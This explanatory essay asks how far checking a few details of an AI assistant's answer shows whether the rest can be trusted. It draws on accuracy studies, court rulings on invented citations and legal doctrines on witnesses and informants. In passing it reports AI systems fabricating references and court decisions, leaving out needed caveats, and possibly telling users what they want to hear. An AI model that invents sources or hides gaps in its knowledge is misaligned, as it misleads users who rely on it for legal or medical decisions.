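AI assistants sometimes get even simple facts wrong. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20% of the answers. More than one assistant named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

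The mistakes Hagar and colleagues found most often seem to have been rarer here. In the BBC's share of the answers, 12% had significant problems separating opinion from fact in the first round of testing, and 3% did in the second, about six months later. Significant problems with accuracy fell less, from 31% to 25%. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because the journalists' accuracy rating also covered how an answer described events and the connections between them.

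The results for individual questions are more useful. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from, compared with 40% for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator and 48% for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. These results fit the objection, but the rate was also 47% for how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, which takes a single number to answer.

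The death toll had kept rising, so older articles gave lower figures. Models seem to be reliable on facts that are both settled and widely repeated, but a number may still be changing or may rarely be repeated. The year of the tenant's statute is settled, while the 30-day limit is just as easy to look up but can be amended by a legislature. An answer based on old pages may therefore give a limit that is no longer the law.

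### When the references are the worst part

Checking only the references can also make an answer look worse than it is. A model writing from memory may explain a familiar subject correctly but invent the references, because thousands of pages explain the subject and few contain any particular reference. If a model got 18 of the tenant's 20 statements right and invented four of the six references, two thirds of the reference checks would fail even though only a tenth of the statements were false.

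Separate medical studies have found acceptable answers and bad citations. In *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology*, ChatGPT and Google Gemini answered patients' questions on ten common topics, and every answer was at least "more correct than incorrect", an undemanding standard. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, researchers asked ChatGPT-4 for citations to justify its ranking of possible diagnoses. Of the 201 it gave, 70 were correct, 91 contained errors and 40 did not exist. Neither study measured the quality of both explanations and citations in the same answers, so it is unknown how often a good explanation comes with bad references.

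References are less often the worst part of an AI answer than they used to be, but systems differ. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used questions based on orthopedic guidelines, ChatGPT-5 fabricated about 7% of its references, and fewer than half of all its references were correct in every detail. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine AI models on surgical questions and found that five invented no references, while Grok 3 invented 34% of its.

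Whether a spot check makes the rest of an answer look better or worse than it is depends on how the system produced the answer. If it copied names and links from pages it had just fetched, those are probably the best part, so a clean check makes the rest look better than it is. If it wrote from memory about a familiar subject, the references may be the worst part, so a failed check makes the rest look worse than it is. If it wrote from memory about an obscure subject, the references and the explanation are both likely to be bad, so a failed check is a good reason to doubt the explanation too.

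The type of check matters too. Opening the links tends to make an answer that used search look better than it is, but reading the pages closely can make it look worse than it is, as with many of the correct AI Overviews in Oumi's test.

A tenant who doesn't know whether the system searched can't simply adjust the result up or down, and would do better to check at least one statement of the kind in doubt. If the answer interprets two court decisions, reading one carefully is a much better way to judge the interpretation of the other than looking up several dates.

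### Two histories of Rome

A reader might learn little about a conclusion from checking even a fair sample of statements, because true statements can support a false conclusion. Elizabeth ran into this problem with the two books on the fall of Rome. She took claims from each book's first few chapters and worked with a group of forecasters, who predicted what the checks would find. Each result was a probability instead of a verdict of true or false.

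*Epistemic Spot Check* (Aceso Under Glass, 2019) investigated six claims in Kyle Harper's book and found two flaws, the mistake about ships and a muddled comparison of how disease and birth rates affect population. Elizabeth, who did the check, also misread one of Harper's claims at least twice and noticed only when writing up the results, so a checker can introduce errors as well as find them. Elizabeth answered "I don't know" when asked whether Harper was right that climate change and disease brought Rome down.

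Bryan Ward-Perkins's book, which gives a mainly military explanation, did slightly better. In *Epistemic Spot Checks* (Aceso Under Glass, 2019), Elizabeth spent 10 to 45 minutes on each question and found no outright disagreements, only some uncertainties. But Elizabeth wrote that the two books "can't both be correct". That may be too strong, since an empire can fall for several reasons, but each book treats the other's main cause as unimportant, and at least one must be wrong about that.

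Elizabeth then reread Harper's book and kept asking how anyone could know what it claimed. This took 17 hours of reading and research, compared with less than 10 for the first attempt, which included about two hours of checking. *Epistemic (Spot Check?): The Fate of Rome Round 2* (Aceso Under Glass, 2019) reports the findings. Harper argues that Rome's peak coincided with unusually good weather between 200 BC and 150 AD. Elizabeth listed the book's five strongest pieces of climate evidence and found that the periods they covered did not match well. Ice cores, for example, indicated stable solar activity until 690 AD, long after the western empire had collapsed. Elizabeth concluded that, if anything, the evidence suggested the good weather had outlasted the empire.

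Harper had also inferred from ancient teeth that Romans suffered more disease than medieval peasants. A medical student who helped Elizabeth thought it equally plausible that the peasants had just as much disease but more calcium. Harper's claim that smallpox caused a plague in the second century held up well, and the student put its probability at 95%. Overall, though, Elizabeth trusted the book much less than after the first check. Most of the new doubts concerned the conclusions Harper drew from simple facts rather than the facts themselves, as the objection predicts. This is one reader's experience with one book by a human author, but the first check was careful and still missed these problems.

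True statements can also mislead because of the order they appear in. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a language model reorder the events in summaries of books and television episodes to imply a different story. In their example, a man is violent before a breakup, but the reordered version makes his violence look like a reaction to the woman going out with someone else. They then tested whether automatic checkers could tell the accurate summaries from the misleading ones. A checker that verified each fact separately scored 50.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Models that judged the whole text did better, but the best scored only 64.

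Zheng and colleagues built these examples deliberately, but AI assistants also produce them unprompted. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot discussed Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to Trump together with the controversy over whether he had given a Nazi salute, wrongly implying that one had caused the other. A reader could have confirmed that Musk resigned and that there was a controversy.

### What the answer leaves out

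Checking what is written cannot reveal an omission, such as Ward-Perkins's near-silence about disease. In medicine, omissions can be the greater danger. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and on variations of those cases. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed, so verifying every recommendation would not have revealed them.

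Wu and colleagues could detect omissions because they compared each AI answer with a list drawn up beforehand. Physicians had written down the things a doctor might plausibly do in each case, 4,249 in all, and specialists had rated how appropriate each one was.

Without such a list, even a grader looking for omissions can miss them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 medical scenarios in which a cautious refusal could itself cause harm. Claude Opus 4.6, following a physician's detailed protocol, found a harmful omission in 551 of the responses it graded. Gemini 3 Flash, using a general scoring guide, found no harmful omission in 477 of those 551. Two physicians who used the general guide agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras blames the guide. Gringras designed the scenarios to provoke omissions, so the results don't show how common omissions are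 in ordinary medical answers.

Leaving out a qualification can be as harmful as leaving out a recommendation. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examined which facts from a news article remained after a discussion between several AI models. When the models dropped caveats or counterevidence, the remaining facts could mislead a reader, even if there were many of them.

The tenant needs something like the physicians' list, from a source other than the answer. The full section of the statute or a government guide for renters may explain when a landlord can miss the deadline, and the landlord's letter probably gives the strongest case against a refund. The tenant might also ask the AI system the same question from the landlord's side. In *IatroBench*, the models gave fuller answers when a question appeared to come from a doctor rather than a patient, so who seems to be asking can change what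 a model leaves out. If the second answer mentions an exception for landlords who act in good faith, the tenant can look that up.

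## What one false detail shows about the rest

When a check fails, because the 2014 court decision doesn't exist or a date in the answer is wrong, the tenant has to decide how far to trust the other statements. Judges have had the same problem with witnesses for more than 300 years. Their maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything"), overstates what one error shows, as the arithmetic of sound and unsound answers suggested. But judges have since attached conditions to the maxim that help identify the errors that do discredit the rest.

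### A rule that became a permission

The maxim appears in English treason trials of the late seventeenth century and is probably older. At first, jurors who concluded that a witness had lied under oath had to disregard the rest of the witness's testimony.

The rule made more sense then than it would now. George Fisher argues in *The Jury's Rise as Lie Detector* that early criminal trials took their authority from the oath, which people believed had divine power to compel the truth. Courts presumed that sworn testimony was true and avoided letting one sworn witness contradict another. People accused of serious crimes could not call sworn witnesses until about 1700, and could not testify under oath themselves until the second half of the nineteenth century. If the oath is the reason to believe a witness, breaking it once removes the reason to believe anything the witness says.

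By the early nineteenth century, English judges were telling juries that they could presume a witness unreliable if the witness had sworn falsely about one fact, but that they did not have to. In 1809 Lord Ellenborough rejected the strict rule requiring that presumption, pointing out that such a witness may still feel bound by an oath afterwards.

Some American courts kept the mandatory version of the rule for longer, but only for lies. In one assault case, an appeal court ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jurors that they could reject part of a corrupt witness's testimony and still accept the rest. One of the appeal judges added that the rule did not cover honest mistakes, which may damage a witness's reputation for ability but not their integrity.

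Many courts now let jurors decide whether to apply the maxim. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *Yang v. Lynch* (2016) that some witnesses lie about one thing and tell the truth about another, while others lie about everything. Only someone responsible for judging a witness's credibility can decide which kind the witness is.

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law, thought that even the permissive version of the maxim was useless. Jurors were always free to disbelieve a liar, so the maxim added nothing, and lawyers used disputes over its wording to win new trials on unimportant points.

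### Two asylum cases

Courts still argue about the maxim in asylum cases, where there is often little evidence apart from the applicant's own account.

Enying Li, a Chinese citizen, asked for asylum in the United States. She said that the authorities had forced her to have an abortion, and that police had detained her for ten days and hit her with an electric stick for holding a Christian service at home. The immigration judge found two problems with her account of the church. Li said she had not been baptized because newcomers had to attend for six to twelve months first, but she also said she had attended for 19 months. She also gave conflicting dates and reasons for getting a passport. The judge disbelieved her account of the church and rejected both claims.

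A divided appeal court upheld the decision. In *Li v. Holder* (2013), Judge Carlos Bea reasoned that people can make mistakes and still be believable, but that someone who deliberately testifies falsely about something important is probably lying about other things too. Li's problems with dates had no bearing on the abortion, but she told both stories and offered no other evidence for either. Bea also worried that if a lie counted only against the claim it concerned, applicants would do well to make as many claims as possible and hope that one held up.

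Judge Morgan Christen dissented. She argued that no court would now decide whether the abortion had happened, and that how well Li explained not being baptized couldn't settle that question. Christen also pointed out that people fleeing persecution often can't bring documents, and that immigration cases took an average of 580 days in 2013, before any appeal, so some inconsistencies are unsurprising.

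Bea's rule also fits the case imperfectly. It requires a deliberate falsehood, but the immigration judge had found two contradictions, which a poor memory for dates can also produce.

Six years earlier, another appeal court had criticized the maxim much more harshly. Henry Kadia said that the police in Cameroon had repeatedly arrested and tortured him for his politics. An immigration judge disbelieved him, and Judge Richard Posner (2007), in *Kadia v. Gonzales*, ordered a new hearing. Some of the supposed inconsistencies were not real. The immigration judge suspected Kadia of forging an affidavit because it misspelled "diehard" as "die heart", as Kadia's own statement did, but that is a common variant in Cameroon. Other inconsistencies were trivial, such as giving an arrest's date as January 8 in one place and January 28 in another, more than four years after it happened.

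Posner called the maxim discredited and cited Wigmore's description of it as "primitive psychology". Witnesses misspeak and exaggerate so often that few trials would reach a judgment if one slip were enough to reject a person's whole testimony. But he thought a judge has to distinguish innocent mistakes from slips that show the witness to be a liar "or his memory completely unreliable", and that other anomalies in Kadia's evidence might have justified disbelieving him.

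Posner also objected that the immigration judge had called Kadia's testimony either exaggerated or completely untrue, and had thought it didn't matter which. It did matter, because a man the police had arrested three times for his politics, rather than six, could still have good reason to fear going home. The number of arrests was not load-bearing, in the sense used for the tenant's answer.

The two opinions are closer than they look, because Bea replied to Posner that the Ninth Circuit applies the maxim only to deliberate falsehoods about something material, never to innocent mistakes. They still differ on whether a lie in one story should discredit a separate one. Alexandra Fleszar's *Finding Firm Ground* (2017), an article in a US Justice Department newsletter, describes the appeal courts as split. The First, Second and Ninth Circuits accept the maxim to varying degrees, while Posner's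 court, the Seventh, is reluctant to use it, even though a 2005 law lets immigration judges consider inaccuracies that don't go to the heart of a claim.

### Which conditions fit an AI system

Courts that use the maxim generally want the falsehood to be deliberate and material, and the rest of the testimony to depend on the same person's word.

The first condition, intent, mostly doesn't apply to AI systems, because a model can assemble a plausible author, title and journal without trying to deceive anyone. In court, intent connected one statement to the next. Someone willing to lie about a church may well be willing to lie about an abortion, whereas someone who muddles two dates in January has shown little beyond a poor memory for dates. With an AI system, the connection has to come from the process that produced the statements. The tenant should ask what went wrong in the false statement,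 and which other statements the system produced in the same way.

Posner's remark about memory allows for a witness who is honest but not worth believing, because they have forgotten the events and unknowingly fill the gaps with guesses.

An invented source is weaker evidence against the rest of an AI answer than against the rest of a person's article, because models invent references as a by-product of writing from memory, not from an intent to deceive. Before chatbots, people very rarely cited papers that didn't exist, so an invented paper was a strong sign of fraud, which is a good reason to distrust everything an author says. Readers may carry that reaction over to AI answers.

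The materiality requirement serves two purposes in court. People tend to lie about things that affect the outcome, so a falsehood about a material point is more likely to be a lie. The requirement also keeps trivial slips from deciding a case. The first purpose is largely irrelevant to an AI answer, apart from any tendency models have to tell users what they want to hear. A model may get a page number and a court's ruling wrong through the same guesswork. The second purpose still matters, because a false claim defeats the conclusion by itself only if the conclusion depends on it.

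The third condition carries over best to AI answers. Bea would not apply the maxim to facts that don't depend on the witness's honesty. Bea discussed an earlier applicant who had been found not credible on a different claim and later had two children in the United States. Nothing she had said before could change that fact. Similarly, the tenant has read the 30-day limit in the statute, so an invented court decision elsewhere in the answer can't cast doubt on it.

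With a witness, though, it is obvious which statements rest on the same person's word. One AI answer can mix statements the model recalled from training, statements it took from web pages, and a few it copied from the tenant's question, such as the date the landlord's list arrived. A mistake in the first group is only weak evidence of mistakes in the other two.

Christen's dissent lists five limits on the maxim that the Second Circuit set out in *Siewe v. Gonzales* (2007). Besides the protection of independently corroborated evidence, two have clear counterparts in checking AI answers. False evidence on a side issue may not be enough to discredit the rest, and applicants who unknowingly submit a forged document should not lose credibility over it. An answer that accurately repeats a mistake from a government guide is in a similar position. The mistake casts doubt on the answer's other statements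 from the guide, but not much on those from the statute. The other two limits, on documents forged to escape persecution and on what frightened people say in airport interviews, have no obvious equivalent.

### An invented reference in an answer from memory

Say the system wrote the tenant's answer without searching, and the 2014 decision does not exist.

The tenant needs another source for the forfeiture rule and should also look up the other five citations, because the same process produced them. After that, the tenant should check other precise details that models tend to get wrong, such as section numbers, quotations and dollar amounts. The general explanation of how deposits work is less suspect because the subject is familiar.

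The invented decision also shows that the model either didn't recognize a gap in its knowledge or didn't report it. A witness who sometimes says "I don't remember" gives the jury a reason to trust the answers that come without hesitation. The model could have said it knew of no decision on forfeiture, but it invented one, so the confident tone of its other statements is no reason to trust them.

How much an invented reference reveals about the answer containing it depends on how often the system invents references. If a system invents nearly all of them, as the worst model tested by Topaz and colleagues did, finding one doesn't help to tell its good answers from its bad ones. An invented reference is more informative when the system seldom makes them up, since the question may have required information the system lacked. For example, a state's case law may be obscure, which would also affect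 the answer's other statements about court decisions.

### A bad link in an answer built by search

If the system searched the web before writing and one of the six links leads to an error page, the error could have several causes, and the tenant can narrow them down.

If the Wayback Machine has a copy of the page at a dead link, the link is just out of date, which is no reason to doubt the answer. If there is no copy but a search for the title finds the page at another address, the model probably garbled the link. Other links in the answer may be garbled too, but the claims they are cited for may still be correct.

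If the tenant can't find the cited page anywhere, the model may have written the citation from memory even though it could search. In that case, some of the answer didn't come from the pages it fetched, and the tenant can't tell how much by reading it. Statements whose sources open and support them are unaffected. Statements without a citation are more doubtful, because the tenant had assumed they came from the search too.

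A link to a page that doesn't support the claim is a worse sign than a dead link, since a garbled address suggests only that other addresses may be garbled. A model that misreports one page may have misreported others, because it read and combined the pages in the same way for every sentence based on the search. If the tenant finds a misreported page, they should read the other sources, starting with the court decisions, which are the easiest to misread.

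Even this can be too harsh. Human authors often misreport sources too, and Jeong found no detectable link between such citations and weak evidence elsewhere in an answer.

### Two expert declarations

In 2025 two American courts had to decide what an AI-made citation error does to the rest of an expert's written testimony.

The first case concerned a Minnesota law against election deepfakes. The state submitted a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. It cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained, according to the law firm Dechert (2024), that he had written bullet points and asked GPT-4o to turn them into paragraphs, leaving the word "cite" in brackets as a reminder to add references later. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with invented sources, and he didn't notice.

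In *Kohls v. Ellison*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Hancock said he stood by the substance of his declaration, including the points with invented sources. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the errors were unintentional and did not dispute his expertise, but she excluded the whole declaration from the motion before her, writing that the invented citations shattered his credibility with the court. The state could not rely on a corrected version. The judge kept a declaration on much the same subject by the state's other expert, Jevin West.

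In the second case, music publishers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. The two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over, and Anthropic's expert, Ms. Chen, cited an article to support a 25% margin of error. The citation gave a title that no article has and listed authors who had never worked together.

In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), Dukanovic explained under penalty of perjury how a citation came to contain errors. A colleague at Anthropic's law firm had found a real article with a Google search, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link with the wrong title and authors. Colleagues who checked the citation opened the article, confirmed that it supported the claim and corrected the volume and page numbers, but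 missed the wrong title and authors. They also missed smaller wording errors in two other citations formatted by Claude.

The publishers asked the court to throw out the whole declaration, as in *Kohls*. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025) also disputed that the real article supported Chen. The article recommends a margin between 10% and 50%, whereas Anthropic had presented 25% as widely accepted.

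In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck only the paragraph of the declaration that contained the bad citation. The judge called the error a plain AI hallucination but distinguished it from Hancock's, because the article existed, the link worked and a person had found it. The error still lowered the credibility of the rest of the declaration, and the judge counted this as a factor in the decision on the sample. The judge set the margin of error at about 11.3%, which required a sample of 5 million conversation records. By the same formula, Anthropic's 25% margin would have required about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5% margin about 26 million.

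Much of the difference depends on which statements came from the same process. In *Concord*, Claude had only formatted citations, and all the known errors are in citations it formatted. One bad citation was a good reason to recheck the others, and rechecking turned up two more errors. It gave little reason to doubt Chen's statistics, which Dukanovic said did not come from Claude, though the publishers complained that the court had not heard from Chen how she prepared the declaration.

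By this standard, *Kohls* looks severe, since Hancock wrote the bullet points himself and GPT-4o invented the articles. But Hancock had reviewed the whole draft and missed the invented articles. Provinzino was troubled that he hadn't checked the references with software, as he usually does for his academic papers. Van Keulen could not see how a person checking Chen's citation by hand had missed a completely different title. A reviewer who misses an error like that may have missed others, so the error is evidence about everything the review was supposed to cover. The same applies when a company says people have checked its AI system's answers.

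But Provinzino's decision was only partly about how much of the declaration was true. The judge would have excluded it even if every point were accurate, because Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury and because invented citations waste the time of courts and opponents. These reasons are partly about deterrence, like Bea's worry about asylum seekers with many claims. The tenant doesn't need to deter a chatbot, and rejecting 19 true statements would only hurt the tenant.

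A more recent ruling shows that a shared process can also extend beyond one person. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026) describes *LeDoux v. Outliers*, in which a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert over several invented citations and then dismissed the plaintiff's claims for lack of evidence. The plaintiff's lawyer had filed dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five documents, and eventually conceded helping to prepare the expert reports. Two AI tools had supplied the false references, which appeared in more than one expert's report. The bad citations therefore had a common origin, even though different people had signed the documents. West's declaration in Minnesota had no such connection to Hancock's, so the judge was right not to discount it because of Hancock's errors.

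### Turning the page

Some readers make the opposite mistake and conclude nothing from an error. The novelist Michael Crichton (2002), in *Why Speculate?*, called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. You read a newspaper article on a subject you know well (physics for Gell-Mann, show business for Crichton) and find it badly wrong, sometimes even confusing cause and effect. Then you turn to the foreign news and read it as if the paper were more reliable about Palestine. Crichton thought this strange because people sensibly discount what a known liar tells them, and he cited *falsus in uno* as the legal version of that practice.

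Crichton's comparison is looser than he made it, because a different reporter probably wrote the foreign news, so the two articles share only an editor, a deadline and the paper's general standards. The argument applies better to an AI system in this respect, because the same model answers the physicist's question about physics and the tenant's question about deposits.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how much people have written about a subject. A specialist who asks about an obscure corner of their own field may get less accurate answers than the system gives to common questions. But specialists also notice misleading interpretations that outsiders miss, so an answer outside a reader's own field may seem better only because the reader can't see its problems.

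A tenant who works as a nurse could ask the same system a nursing question and use their expertise to check the reasoning as well as the dates. This would test the system without directly checking its answer on deposits, and the test would be more useful the more similar the two questions were. Asking how the state's rules on nurse staffing apply to a particular night shift would be a better test than asking how to take a pulse.

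## What several true details show about the rest

Often all of the tenant's checks pass. Suppose the statute did take effect in 2009, the limit is 30 days, and the 2014 decision is on the court's website. The tenant then has to decide how much these results should raise their confidence in the forfeiture rule, which they can't check.

American judges have argued about this inference since the 1950s, in cases about informants. An informant tells the police where a suspect will be, what the suspect will look like and what crime they are committing. The police can confirm the place and the appearance by looking, and a judge later decides whether that gave them enough reason to believe the accusation. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability well short of proof, for an arrest or a search warrant. To stop someone briefly, the police need only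 reasonable suspicion, a lower standard.

### Draper and Spinelli

In September 1956, an informant named Hereford told a federal narcotics agent in Denver that James Draper had gone to Chicago to fetch three ounces of heroin. Hereford described Draper's build and clothes and said he would return by train on the morning of the 8th or the 9th, carrying a tan zipper bag and walking fast. On the 9th, the agent saw a man who matched the whole description get off a train from Chicago, arrested him without a warrant, and found the heroin in his hand.

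In *Draper v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrest. The agent had confirmed everything except the heroin, so the majority thought he had reasonable grounds to believe that the "remaining unverified bit" was true too. Justice William Douglas dissented, pointing out that walking fast with a zipper bag is not evidence of a crime and that the agent had never tried to find out how Hereford knew about the heroin.

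But Hereford had been giving the agent information for about six months, and it had always been accurate. The majority also relied on that record, so the case doesn't show how much the confirmed details were worth on their own.

Ten years later, in *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a much less detailed tip. An informant told the FBI that William Spinelli was taking bets over two telephones and gave their numbers. Agents found that both phones were in a St. Louis apartment and listed under another person's name, and they saw Spinelli go there. The Court held that this did not justify a search warrant. The majority wrote that such a thin report could have come from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar". But an informant who knew Draper's train and clothes had probably learned about him in a reliable way.

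Justice Byron White agreed with the result in *Spinelli* but had doubts about the reasoning in *Draper*. In one of his examples, an informant says there is gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 in detail. White thought that if the police confirmed the description of 201, this would hardly make the claim about 607 more believable. In another example, an informant says there are drugs in a locked safe in Apartment 300, and the building's manager confirms everything except the safe's contents. White doubted that this helped much either, because the informant might have heard about the safe from someone else or guessed what was in it.

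White thought the phones were better evidence than that because they were relevant to the accusation. Someone who uses two phones in an apartment away from home is probably running a business there, and bookmaking requires several phones.

### Gates and the anonymous letter

On May 3, 1978, the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a couple named Lance and Sue Gates. *Fourth Amendment* (Moore, 1983) reprints the letter. The writer said that the couple made their living selling drugs and had more than $100,000 worth in their basement. The writer also said that Sue was about to drive their car to Florida, leave it to be loaded with drugs, and fly home, and that Lance would fly down and drive the car back.

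A detective learned that Lance had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for May 5. Federal agents watched him land, go to a hotel room registered to Sue, and drive north the next morning with a woman in the couple's car. Based on this and the letter, a judge issued a warrant. When the couple got home, the police searched the car and found about 350 pounds of marijuana.

Three levels of Illinois courts ruled that the warrant was invalid. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). The majority reasoned that an informant who is "right about some things" is "more probably right about other facts", including the claim about drugs.

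The majority took those words from White's opinion in *Spinelli*, where he was describing the argument behind *Draper* before going on to question it. A search for the phrase would not reveal this. Justice John Paul Stevens noted White's doubts in a footnote to his dissent in *Gates*.

The majority also gave a better reason for believing the letter. Anyone could have found out some of what it contained, such as the couple's address. But the writer had also predicted the couple's movements over the next few days, which outsiders can't ordinarily do. The majority inferred that the writer had probably learned the travel plans from the couple or someone close to them, and so might well know about the drugs too. It conceded that the source could have been a talkative neighbor or a travel agent.

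Stevens stressed a detail that the letter got wrong. It said Sue would fly home after dropping off the car, but the agents saw a woman leave with Lance, and the detective reported that Sue was driving north. Stevens argued that this mistake weakened the claim about the basement. If one of them had always stayed in Bloomingdale, they might have been guarding something valuable there, but both were more than a thousand miles away. He also argued that the actual trip looked more ordinary than the one in the letter. It would be odd for a wife to drive to Florida and immediately fly back, but many couples meet there and drive home together, and the highway Sue and Lance took is also the road to Disney World. The majority replied that police informants had never had to be infallible.

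Moore objects that the police had confirmed only innocent activity, and argues that they should have to confirm something criminal. That would make a tip much safer to act on, but the police would then have direct evidence of a crime and would hardly need to infer the unconfirmed details from the confirmed ones. For someone judging whether a source is well informed, who could have known a detail matters more than whether it is incriminating.

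### A parked car and a plaid shirt

Two later cases depended on who could have known the details. In 1987, an anonymous caller told the police in Montgomery, Alabama, that Vanessa White would leave a particular apartment at a particular time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken taillight. The caller said she would drive to Dobey's Motel with about an ounce of cocaine in a brown attaché case. The police found the car outside the building, watched a woman get into it, and followed her for four miles along the most direct route to the motel. They stopped her just before she reached it.

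In *Alabama v. White* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court gave little weight to the caller's prediction that the car would be outside the building. Anyone could have predicted that, because the car was presumably there when the call came in. The prediction of where the driver would go mattered more, because few people know someone else's plans. The majority still called it a close case, even though it was deciding only whether the police had reasonable suspicion for a stop. Stevens dissented again, writing that neighbors often know when someone leaves home and where they are going, and that for all the police knew, Vanessa White worked the evening shift at the motel.

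The drugs the police found didn't match the tip very well. The attaché case held marijuana, and the only cocaine mentioned was three milligrams in her purse, about a ten-thousandth of an ounce. The caller was right about the car, the journey and her having drugs, but badly wrong about the amount.

The second case began in 1995, when an anonymous caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found three young black men there, searched the one in a plaid shirt, and found a gun in his pocket. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the search was illegal. The state argued that the accurate description showed the tip was reliable, but anyone who could see the bus stop could have given that description. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a tip has to be reliable "in its assertion of illegality",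 and that identifying the right person isn't enough.

The gun was there, but the Court refused to count that in the tip's favor because the officers didn't know it before the search. The tenant should apply the same standard. If a lawyer later confirms the forfeiture rule, that won't mean looking up the statute's year was a good way to check the rule.

These cases can't show how often the inference succeeds. Defendants go to court to keep out evidence the police have found, so in all five cases there was something to find. Innocent people the police stopped because a description matched them rarely appear in the record. Douglas complained in *Draper* that the people who ask for the Fourth Amendment's protection are usually criminals, which makes judges reluctant to apply it. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted in *J.L.* that Florida had given the Court no data on how reliable anonymous tips are.

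The judges were also deciding only whether the police could look further. In *Gates*, the confirmed travel plans justified opening the trunk, and the marijuana inside was the evidence of the crime. But the tenant may be tempted to stop checking after three successful lookups.

### What makes a detail diagnostic

A diagnostic detail is one that a reliable source would probably get right and an unreliable one probably would not. Its strength is a ratio of two probabilities:

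ratio = P(detail is right | source is reliable) / P(detail is right | source is unreliable)

A correct detail multiplies the odds that its source is reliable by the chance that a reliable source would get that detail right, divided by the chance that an unreliable source would.

Suppose the police receive 1,000 letters like the one about the Gateses. Of the writers, 200 know the couple's business, and the other 800 are guessing or have a grudge. Everyone gets the couple's address right, so the ratio is 1, and confirming the address leaves the chance that a writer is well informed at 20%. Now suppose that 80% of the well-informed writers predict the travel plans correctly and only 8% of the others do, so the ratio is 10. That makes 160 correct predictions from well-informed writers and 64 from the others, so confirming a prediction raises the chance that its writer is well informed to 160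 out of 224, or 71%.

The plaid shirt in *J.L.* didn't help the state because its ratio was close to 1. The numbers for the letter are invented. Stevens would have argued for a figure above 8%, since a neighbor could know the couple's travel plans without knowing anything about drugs.

The same arithmetic applies to the detail that was wrong. Suppose 30% of the 160 well-informed writers would be mistaken about how Sue got home, perhaps because the couple changed their plans, and 60% of the other 64 would be. The chance that the writer is well informed then falls from 71% to 56%. If both groups made that mistake equally often, the chance would stay at 71%, and the majority treated the mistake roughly that way.

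In the earlier example of sound and unsound answers, each pass had a ratio of about 1.6, so matching one detail with a ratio of 10 would take five such passes.

Multiplying the ratios of several details works only if getting one right doesn't make the others more likely to be right, apart from what it shows about the source. The caller in Alabama knew the Plymouth's make, color and body style and its broken taillight, but could have learned all four from one look at the parking lot. Similarly, if an answer gives the right court, year and names for the 2014 decision, they may all come from a single reference, so the tenant should count them as about one detail.

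A detail also has a ratio near 1 if the source got it from the person doing the checking. *Probable Cause*, a guide to the law on informants from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, warns that an informant who buys drugs under police supervision shows little reliability by doing so, because the informant is only following instructions. The tenant told the AI system when the landlord's list arrived, so the same date in the answer is no evidence that the system is reliable on tenancy law.

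### Details in an AI answer

Suppose the tenant's answer also states that tenants won 1,204 of the 1,873 deposit claims that the state's small claims courts decided last year. It cites a table in an appendix to the courts' annual report, and the tenant opens the report and finds both numbers. The tenant wants to know whether the system read the sources it cites or wrote from memory, and starts by thinking that the chances are even. The probabilities in this table are invented:

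| Correct detail | Chance of getting it right after reading the source | Chance of getting it right from memory | Ratio | Chance that the system read the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the statute | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| The 30-day limit | 98% | 70% | 1.4 | 58% |
| 1,204 of 1,873 claims | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99% |

A model can recall the year of a well-known statute without reading anything for this answer, so a correct year is almost no evidence that it read a source. The numbers from the appendix are strong evidence that it did, and of the tenant's details they are the most like the travel plans in *Gates*.

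Easy details are more useful when they are wrong. With these figures, a wrong year would lower the chance that the system read the statute from 50% to 9%, and a wrong count would lower the chance that it read the report by about as much.

An exact, obscure figure can also help to rule out a citation that the system added after writing the claim. A model is unlikely to have produced 1,204 and 1,873 from memory and then found a table that happened to agree. This is evidence only about the sentence containing the figures, since the system could still have written the next sentence from memory and cited the same report.

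The figures may also have come from somewhere other than the table, as the travel plans might have come from a travel agent. A news story may have quoted them, or the system may have seen only a preview in its search results. The tenant can search for the two numbers together. If dozens of pages repeat them, a model could have learned them in training, so, like the car in the parking lot, they are weaker evidence that the system read the table.

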